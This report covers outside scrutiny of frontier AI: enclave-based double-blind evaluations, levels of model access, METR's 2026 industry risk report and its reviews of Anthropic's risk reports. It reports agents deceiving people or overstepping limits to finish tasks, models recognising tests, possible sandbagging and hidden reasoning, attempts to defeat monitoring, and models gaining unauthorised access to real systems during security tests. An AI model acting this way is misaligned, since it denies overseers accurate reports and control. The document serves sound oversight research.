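In 2024, AISI and Anthropic tried an enclave with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for computing on private data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which ran in under two hours. It used a public biology dataset and GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, so neither side had any secrets to protect.

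In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an enclave on Google's cloud, with neither side revealing its secrets. One tester, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

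The name "double-blind" is open to dispute. In medicine, the term means that neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, which keeps their expectations from affecting the results. AVERI's graders knew whose model they were grading, so the test was blind only in that each side kept its secrets from the other.

It is also uncertain how well the prompts were hidden. Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but Trask and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report. The engineers found it too hard to rebuild the model from open-source parts, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would run without AVERI being able to inspect it or check it against an approved list. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to check that it matched the published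 source.

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the company that owns the computer. In this test, Google owned the computer and had also developed the model, so AVERI relied on Google for part of its protection from Google. Google would probably have had to deceive its partners deliberately to read the prompts, whereas an ordinary API can expose them if someone forgets to switch off a log. This is an improvement, because accidental leaks were one of the main problems the project set out to solve, but it does not prove that Google could not read the prompts.

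The test had other limits. Flash-Lite was a small model from 2025, and much larger models will need many connected enclaves. The technical report describes how the test worked but gives no scores, so readers cannot tell from it how safe the model was. Employees of Google and its partners wrote the report, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists Google among the early funders of the software. An enclave alone also does not show that customers use the model that was tested. Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle to wider use is now the time people spend on contracts and code review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure testing that is possible and what developers have put in place.

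### What each level of access can show

AVERI could send prompts and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. This is enough to learn whether a model complies with harmful requests and whether known tricks bypass its safeguards. It can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, because a success is hard to fake. If the developer supplies a version without safeguards, testers can estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them. But when a model fails a test, a black-box tester often cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or is hiding it.

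With grey-box access, the assessor also sees some of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may be able to train it further. The probabilities make rare behaviour easier to detect. If a model gives a certain one-word answer once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester would need about 10,000 attempts on average to see it once, while a grey-box tester could read the probability directly. Further training can show whether an ability that the developer tried to remove comes back easily.

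White-box access covers the weights, the training data and all of the model's internal activity. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* lists problems that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, including suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, sometimes with no mention of it in their written reasoning. An assessor with white-box access can alter the internal activity linked to that recognition and check whether the model then behaves worse.

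More access does not help equally with every question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model they could see, how many queries they could make and how large they were. They tried three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The auditors estimated how differently 1,650 small models treated two groups. More queries and larger auditors helped more than access to the models' internals.
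- **Manipulated evidence.** The auditors had to spot when a developer had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input. Internal access was decisive.
- **Lies.** The auditors judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Seeing the internal layer nearest the output was crucial, and deeper layers added little. When the lies were of a new kind, more access sometimes made the auditors worse.

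An assessor checking for discrimination could therefore accept more queries instead of access to the weights, but one who suspects doctored evidence should not. The results on manipulation come from small models that the researchers built, so they are weak evidence of how much access a frontier model's assessor would need. Goyal and colleagues also knew the right answers in advance, which a real auditor would not. Their figures are a lower bound on what each level of access allows, because a better-designed auditor might do more with the same access.

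Developers rarely grant white-box access to outsiders because an assessor who can read the weights can copy them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a compromise. The assessor would send requests to measure or alter the model's internal activity to an enclave, which would carry them out without revealing the weights. A filter would then check and limit everything that leaves the enclave. The hardware exists, but nobody has built and tested the tools for running the measurements. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has worked on a similar design with Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave services.

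A limit on the amount of output would protect weights well. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, fills a million megabytes. If the filter released one megabyte a day, copying the model would take more than 2,700 years. But a description of a new training method or a dozen of the assessor's questions could fit in a few kilobytes, so somebody also has to check what the output contains. The developer must trust that person to catch its secrets, and the assessor must trust them not to remove unfavorable results.

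### The security risks of access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to match each kind of access to its security risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and a total of 39 experts. Google supported the project financially or otherwise, and staff from developers took part. The resulting matrix rates a risk as high if the access is a main means of attack, medium if it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. Part of it looks like this, with a dash where the authors gave no rating:

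| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

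Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that permission to change a model's internals carries the most. Even a thief who can only query a model can collect its answers and train a copy on them.

The ratings do not measure total danger. Sending queries is rated higher than reading internals for getting round safeguards only because attackers mainly use queries for this. The matrix also leaves out how much risk an assessor adds. Millions of customers can already query a released model, so letting an assessor do the same adds almost no risk, unless the assessor receives a version without safeguards. Access to an unreleased model can add more, because the assessor may be the only outsider who has it. The authors call their ratings indicative and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical.

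Outside access has led to at least one serious leak. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. An enclave would have made that much harder, because the researchers would never have held a copy. A more ordinary danger is an account that stays open after a test ends, so Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords and keys that expire automatically.

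## How METR turned private evidence into a public report in 2026

An assessor who has seen a developer's confidential information still has to agree with the developer on what to publish. METR worked this out with four developers at once in early 2026. The previous November, METR (2025) had set a goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. It planned to assess whole companies instead of individual models and to combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

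Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and METR published the result as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on 19 May 2026. METR concluded that the AI agents these companies were running internally plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment without human knowledge. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

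### From questionnaire to public report

The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and let it read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. The companies also answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving.

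METR also ran its own tests. According to its June 2026 progress report, it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It added public evidence, such as tests of released models and the "system cards" that developers publish to describe new models.

The questionnaire was less flexible than an interview. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (July 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who ran the exercise, explains that METR had to plan its whole argument about risk before writing the questions, because each one needed an obvious link to misalignment (a model pursuing goals that its developer did not intend). METR could ask whether a model reasoned in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read, but it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. An open question like that might have revealed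 a danger that nobody at METR had thought of. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could disclose. During this process, which took months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. Cotra recalls that many new considerations came up once the group could talk to a wider range of peers. Confidentiality therefore disadvantaged METR as well as its readers, because METR had to do much of its thinking without colleagues who might have corrected it.

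METR wrote the industry-wide report from the approved facts and the public evidence. The report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements. METR sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

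### What the companies could and could not control

The agreements gave no company the right to approve the public report, so a company that disliked METR's conclusion could not block or weaken it. Some earlier arrangements had required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. METR did not always have this protection afterwards, either. Anthropic held a veto over the review that Jurkovic and colleagues published in October.

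Each company could have METR remove a non-public fact about it or publish the fact without the company's name. Suppose METR had learned that one of the four companies had nobody on duty at weekends to stop a misbehaving agent. If METR published this without the name, readers would know that such gaps exist at large developers, which is most of what they need to judge the overall danger. It would not help a customer choose between the four, or a regulator decide which of them to inspect. If the company had the fact removed, the public would not learn of the gap.

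METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Buck Shlegeris classifies the report as deliberately very hard to use for comparisons. In his view, comparisons put pressure on companies to behave better but also make it riskier for them to share information. METR prioritized getting the information. This choice is hardest on the most careful company, because when the report describes something bad without naming the company responsible, readers may suspect any of the four. The careful company could deny that it was responsible, but if three companies did that, readers could identify the fourth.

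METR placed a redaction statement at the top of the report. In such a statement, an assessor tells readers whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. METR stated that, except where the report noted it, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Without such an assurance, readers would have to wonder whether the missing facts would overturn the findings.

The assurance depends on METR's judgement of what was important, which METR calls subjective. METR acknowledges that companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark where. A passage with no note may therefore be missing details, and readers cannot tell whether those details would have made the alarming claims more vivid or the reassuring ones more convincing.

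Another limit would remain even if METR's judgement were perfect, because its conclusions were about the industry as a whole. Three companies might watch their agents closely while a fourth barely did. The finding that a small rogue deployment was plausible might hold with or without the fact about the fourth company. METR could then honestly leave that fact out of its redaction statement, even though a regulator responsible for that company would want to know it.

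For its November review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and, separately, whether any findings depended significantly on what it removed. Separating these disclosures helps because a reader who knows that a company cut something can at least ask what it was.

METR said it made these concessions because its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, which affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

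Each of these omissions is easy to defend, because careful writers cut claims that are weak and beside the point. Together they would bias the report if METR was more lenient with weak claims that flattered a company, and its summary does not make clear whether it was. It is reasonable to assume that the report is a little more favorable to the individual companies than the evidence was. The main conclusion should be less affected, because METR describes the omitted claims as marginal to it. METR is also funded by donations, according to its website, so the companies could threaten its access but not its income.

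### Silent exit and the unravelling argument

The largest concession was silent exit, a developer's right to leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. A company could leave this way until it approved the first non-public fact about itself. METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave their approvals, so a company could apparently have read METR's findings about it and then left. METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. No company is known to have done so.

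An argument from economics helps to show what readers lose because of this right. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows how good its product is and can prove it to buyers, but cannot be forced to. They showed that nearly every seller will disclose, including most sellers of poor products, if buyers notice when a seller stays silent and think about why. Economists call this unravelling.

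Ten hypothetical developers have models with different levels of risk, from 1 (safest) to 10 (most dangerous). Each can prove its level or stay silent. If all ten stay silent, readers will assume that each is average, at 5.5, so the developers at levels 1 to 5 gain by disclosing. The remaining five average 8, so those at 6 and 7 disclose too. The last three average 9, so the developer at 8 discloses, and then the one at 9 does for the same reason. The developer at 10 can stay silent, but readers will know its level because it is the only one left.

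The argument holds only if disclosure does the developer little harm, readers can believe it, and they know when the developer had something to disclose and chose not to. Some of these conditions are doubtful for AI companies even without silent exit. A safe company may also refuse to disclose to protect trade secrets, and readers who assume the worst will then judge it unfairly. Shlegeris notes that an assessor who marks companies down for silence, as AI Lab Watch did with Google, is also easy to discredit, especially among a company's employees, who may know more than the assessor.

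Silent exit removes the last condition, since readers cannot hold a refusal against a company if they never hear of it. METR's report named four companies, whereas the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index graded nine, so at least five of those nine were absent from METR's report. Their absence is no reason to suspect them, because METR may never have approached them, and outsiders cannot distinguish a company that left from one that was never approached.

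METR's ordinary confidentiality rules make an exit hard to detect in other ways. METR (2026) described these rules on 17 February 2026, one day after the assessment window opened. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoid naming its developer even when everyone in the conversation knows who it is. METR also warns them against confirming that they do not have access to something, because this "reveals information by exclusion". If staff freely said which companies they were not working with, a refusal to comment on a company would imply that they were working with it.

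For the same reason, an assessor who has promised silent exit cannot safely announce that nobody left, even when it is true. If the assessor announced this whenever it could, readers would infer from a missing announcement that somebody had left. The lack of an announcement is therefore not evidence of an exit.

An example with invented numbers gives some idea of how much readers can lose. Suppose 400 companies enter an assessment and the assessor makes a bad finding about a quarter of them. Of the companies with a bad finding, 80% leave. Of the others, 10% leave, perhaps because of legal costs or a change of management.

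| | Stay | Leave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad finding | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| No bad finding | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Total | 290 | 110 | 400 |

Readers of the published report see the 290 companies that stayed. Only 20 of them (7%) have a bad finding, compared with 25% of the companies that entered. If exits were visible, readers would also know which 110 companies left, and each of those would have a 73% chance (80 out of 110) of having a bad finding.

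More generally, let *b* be the share of companies with a bad finding, *p* the fraction of those that leave and *q* the fraction of the others that leave. Among the companies that remain, the share with a bad finding is b(1 − p) / [b(1 − p) + (1 − b)(1 − q)]. If a company visibly leaves, the probability that it had a bad finding is bp / [bp + (1 − b)q].

When companies can leave silently, readers can't tell them apart from companies that never took part. Suppose 400 companies never took part, and a quarter of them would have had a bad finding. Readers then see 510 absent companies, and 180 of those had, or would have had, a bad finding. The chance that any one absent company is among the 180 is 35%, not much above the 25% that readers would have assumed before the assessment began. A company with a bad finding therefore loses very little by leaving.

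Making exits visible would add the missing information, but it would also change how companies behave. Some of the 80 would stay because leaving would draw attention to them. Others might refuse to enter. The assessor could expose these refusals by publishing its list of invitations, but a refusal would reveal less than an exit made after reading a private report, because a company that refuses at the start has not yet seen what the assessor will find.

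The signal also weakens if many companies have innocent reasons to leave. If 40% of the companies without a bad finding left, instead of 10%, the chance that a visible exit meant a bad finding would fall from 73% to 40%, so readers who still assumed a bad finding would be wrong 60% of the time.

An assessor could also publish how many companies entered and how many finished, without naming the ones that left. That would work well with 400 companies, but if there were only a handful, journalists and competitors would soon try to work out which ones had left, and they might well succeed.

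METR's pilot named only four companies, so the example's percentages don't apply to it, but the effect runs in the same direction. It hardly weakens METR's alarming conclusion. If agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment even at companies that stayed to the end, there is little reason to expect better of a company that left. The effect weakens the reassuring conclusion more, because a company whose agents could have hidden a large rogue deployment would have had a strong reason to leave. That conclusion therefore can't be extended beyond the four companies METR named.

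### What private access added

People who study only public evidence can establish a minimum level of danger from AI by pointing to what released models have done. It is much harder for them to establish a maximum, since a company may have a far more capable model that it has not released. METR's access helped most with establishing the maximum. In its progress report, METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it state limits on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

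METR organised its case like a criminal investigation, around means, motive and opportunity. Private evidence contributed something different to each.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. In one benchmark, an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. The agents did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need to survive. An outsider could have run many of the same tests on released models, but weak results would have been little evidence about the companies' best internal models, which METR was able to test directly.

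METR drew its evidence on agents' motives from public reports, incidents that companies described to it privately, and cheating it caught in its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This second finding is more credible than it would be if METR had searched only public sources, but it still depends on companies noticing such incidents and choosing to report them.

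Opportunity depends on whether a company would catch an agent that misbehaved. METR found that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard tasks, so a company that monitors this reasoning has a good chance of spotting a plan to do harm. That finding relied partly on facts about the models' design that outsiders could not learn. Cotra reports that all four companies said their models did not reason in a hidden code called neuralese, and METR partly had to trust them. It could partly check this by testing models on four benchmarks without letting them write out any reasoning, since a model that could reason at length in neuralese would probably still have done well.

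The most direct evidence on monitoring came from a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and tried to defeat the software that monitors its agents. No public document could have supplied this kind of evidence. However, an Anthropic employee had started the collaboration separately from the pilot, and it covered only one of the four companies. For the other three, METR relied more on what the companies told it. METR concluded from all its evidence that the companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It also concluded that a skilled person could get past the monitoring, though current models would find that very hard.

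The public report could also have helped the companies learn from each other. Cotra argues that competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details of their safety work in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly through publication. But a description is only useful in practice if it is detailed enough for another company to copy the method and see whether it works, and anonymity and redaction remove some of that detail. For example, a developer that reads about an unnamed competitor's successful safeguard does not know whom to ask about it.

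Publishing hundreds of pages of evidence also lets outsiders judge the assessor. If METR had published only its verdict, they could not have told whether its investigation was thorough or lenient towards the companies. Cotra wants readers to be able to form their own view of what the facts mean. METR's report partly allows this. Readers can follow its argument from means to motive to opportunity and disagree with any step, but they cannot examine the facts that the companies removed.

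Cotra does not think better agreements of this kind would fully solve the problem. She is attracted to a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to make nearly all AI research public, including training code and experiments, while keeping model weights secret. Outside scientists would then no longer have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and they could discuss the evidence with anyone from the start. Cotra accepts that this would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside auditing, and especially wants to place more assessors inside companies.

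METR's findings would also soon be out of date. METR published them nine weeks after the assessment window closed, and it already expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December, METR's home page featured its investigations of individual developers but no second report on the industry.

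## Outside reviews of a company's own risk report

In the four-company exercise, METR itself wrote the argument about risk. With Anthropic, it has more often reviewed an argument the company wrote. It reads the full text, including the confidential passages, and says publicly whether the argument holds. Reviewing takes less work because the company has already gathered the evidence, but the company also chooses which dangers to discuss and which facts to offer. Buck Shlegeris classifies METR as a "reviewer" in this work, rather than a "producer" of an assessment.

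METR's *Updates* page lists five such reviews of Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026. By the end, Anthropic was giving METR much more access than at the start but also redacting far more of what METR wanted to publish.

### The 2025 pilot

The first review concerned sabotage, which Anthropic defined as a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models the company had deployed by that summer. They considered nine routes to catastrophe, including one in which a model poisons the training data of its successors. Against all nine, they argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning on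 complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave METR. On 20 August Anthropic sent METR a draft showing the planned redactions, soon followed by a critique from one of its internal teams. It also shared sample data from its tests. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of ten assumptions METR wanted to rely on, for example that no training had quietly reduced the abilities in question. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

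A question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its risk report. Developers look for bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, but training that penalises what the model writes there can teach it to leave such thoughts out. Anthropic first answered that Opus 4 had come under negligible pressure of this kind. METR could not search the training records itself, so it asked for details. Anthropic then checked the records and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

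Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions publicly. METR considered their scope, the company's reasons, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether any missing information was relevant to its disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, and Anthropic marked each one in the text. They included details of how the company filters training data and how its models differ across generations. METR found them justified. Only two mattered to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computation, adjusted for better algorithms, went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic summarized for readers what it had shared on both points. METR could not verify the computation estimate.

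METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything that revealed them, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited, and said it only slightly reduced its confidence. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication and made no changes.

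An earlier version of METR's review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version raised three significant issues and nine minor ones, after Anthropic resolved many of the original complaints by revising its report. These revisions improved the report's argument, which does not in itself make the model safer.

It is hard to tell from redactions alone how much evidence readers are missing, as two reviews in the spring of 2026 showed. In its March review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and the company answered more than two dozen questions. The February report on automated research, which METR reviewed in May, contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Yet it relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary,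 according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to omit that evidence. In its original review, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because of flaws in the survey.

### Agreement with little confidence, October 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight claims behind that estimate, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.

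Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had just given six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but the reviewers had started before that and did not have the same access. Anthropic did not use its veto or its right to redact, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

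METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss most of this. The conclusion is also likely to weaken as models improve, because it depends mainly on limits to their capabilities that developers are working to remove.

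Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If their reading is correct, readers of the public version should lower their opinion of the monitoring, but they cannot tell by how much without seeing the examples.

Anthropic deserves some credit for supplying the damaging examples and letting METR publish the criticism. But the reviewers had no other source, and a company that left such examples out of its internal report as well would have received a more favourable review. An assessor who sees only what a company has written may therefore penalise it for being candid.

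### Most of the best evidence redacted, November 2026

On 5 November METR published two documents from a much deeper investigation. One reviewed the August report's section on automated research, using the private version and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research.

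Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares how the two versions of the August report described that speed-up. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but readers could not tell from it whether the company meant 1.2 or 1.97.

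The other document was METR's own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

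Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

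When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The benchmark figures alone therefore can't show whether Anthropic had sped up a little or a lot. METR settled on "about twice" using other evidence, but the published text omits most of the best of that evidence.

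The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic alone decided what to remove. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing something sensitive. Anthropic's reason was that the material could accelerate other developers, which METR reported without endorsing. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them for the same reason. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

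| | 2025 pilot | October 2026 review | November 2026 review | November 2026 speed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full draft, written answers, one staff interview | Internal report only | Private report and extensive other data | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews |
| What readers could not see | A few technical details | Some examples of how monitoring worked | Some non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
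| Who judged the redactions | METR, at Anthropic's request | Anthropic withheld examples, and METR reported their effect | METR described those that mattered | Anthropic decided, and METR listed what was missing |
| Verdict | Risk low | Risk low, as a best guess | Risk low, threshold plausibly crossed | About twice the earlier pace |
| Confidence | Slightly reduced by one disagreement | Doubtful that a higher risk would show up | "Plausible" for the threshold | 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise |

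METR also guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but a researcher who sets up experiments quickly may still have to wait for a training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The 80% matters because "twice as fast" covers every cause of progress, whereas Anthropic's statement in August was about AI's contribution. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 2.1 if the pace has tripled, and about 1.2 if it is 1.3 times the old one. METR's headline is compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but also with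 AI having doubled it. The evidence that might narrow the range is largely unavailable to readers.

### The statement of 10 November

Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its safety policy, the threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

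It is unclear whether METR forced the admission. The dates fit, and Anthropic had told the public in August that it was still below a factor of two. But its private estimate was already close to two by then, and its reasons differed from METR's, which concerned the models of July. McCandlish had also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, so both organisations may have read the same data in the same way. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks talking to Anthropic's researchers, and either group could have influenced the other well before either organisation published anything. A company that is selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose what might matter to investors.

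METR's influence on the pilot is much easier to trace because METR recorded which question led Anthropic to investigate and noted that the company then revised parts of its report.

### Errors a reviewer can find

A reviewer can find some weaknesses in an argument without any access. In the pilot, Anthropic cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into ignoring its safeguards as evidence that the model could not carry out a complex plan. METR saw almost no connection between the two. It also disputed Anthropic's assumption that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since doing so might mislead researchers about the longer-term trend while the model waited for a better opportunity.

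The August 2026 report contains a more elaborate argument for reviewers to examine. Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and supports this with four arguments based on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the specific training of the new models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are reasonably independent.

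Suppose, for illustration, that a reader starts at a 20% chance of misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each independent argument halves the odds. Four such arguments bring the odds to 1 to 64, a chance of about 1.5%. If two of the four only repeat what the others show, the odds fall only to 1 to 16, a chance of about 6%. Arguments could overlap in this way if, for example, a model passed both the old and new tests because it recognised them as tests. An outsider can raise the objection that arguments overlap from the public text, but someone with the private version has a better chance of settling it.

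### Facts a reviewer cannot supply

Facts that the company has left out are much harder for a reviewer to notice, especially if the company does not know them itself. On 30 July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. They scanned these and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

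In March, METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. Neither organisation could have taken the January incident into account. The incident might not have changed the verdict, since the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a record of unauthorised access to a real system is relevant to a report on sabotage. After the pilot, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into finding and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

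Safeguards can also fail to operate as described. The Next Web reported that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were off for 133 million conversations with contractors, over eleven months ending in April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed this in August. A reviewer who read an account of the filters during those months could have found the reasoning sound and still overestimated how much the filters covered.

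Interviews can help an assessor catch wrong answers. For the pilot, METR asked to question employees who had not seen the company's responses to its checklist, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers. METR had completed only one interview when it published. If one in ten well-informed employees knows that an answer is wrong and would say so, an interview with one of them chosen at random has a 10% chance of exposing the error. Fifteen interviews, about as many as METR held in 2026, would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵). However, volunteers are not a random sample, and interviews can't reveal a fact that nobody in the company knows, as with the January incident.

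Handing over the raw records works better. In August it helped even before METR had read any transcripts, because Anthropic's staff had to look at what they were sending. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. However, it ran that search itself and used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage.

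## Who decides what assessors inside a company may publish

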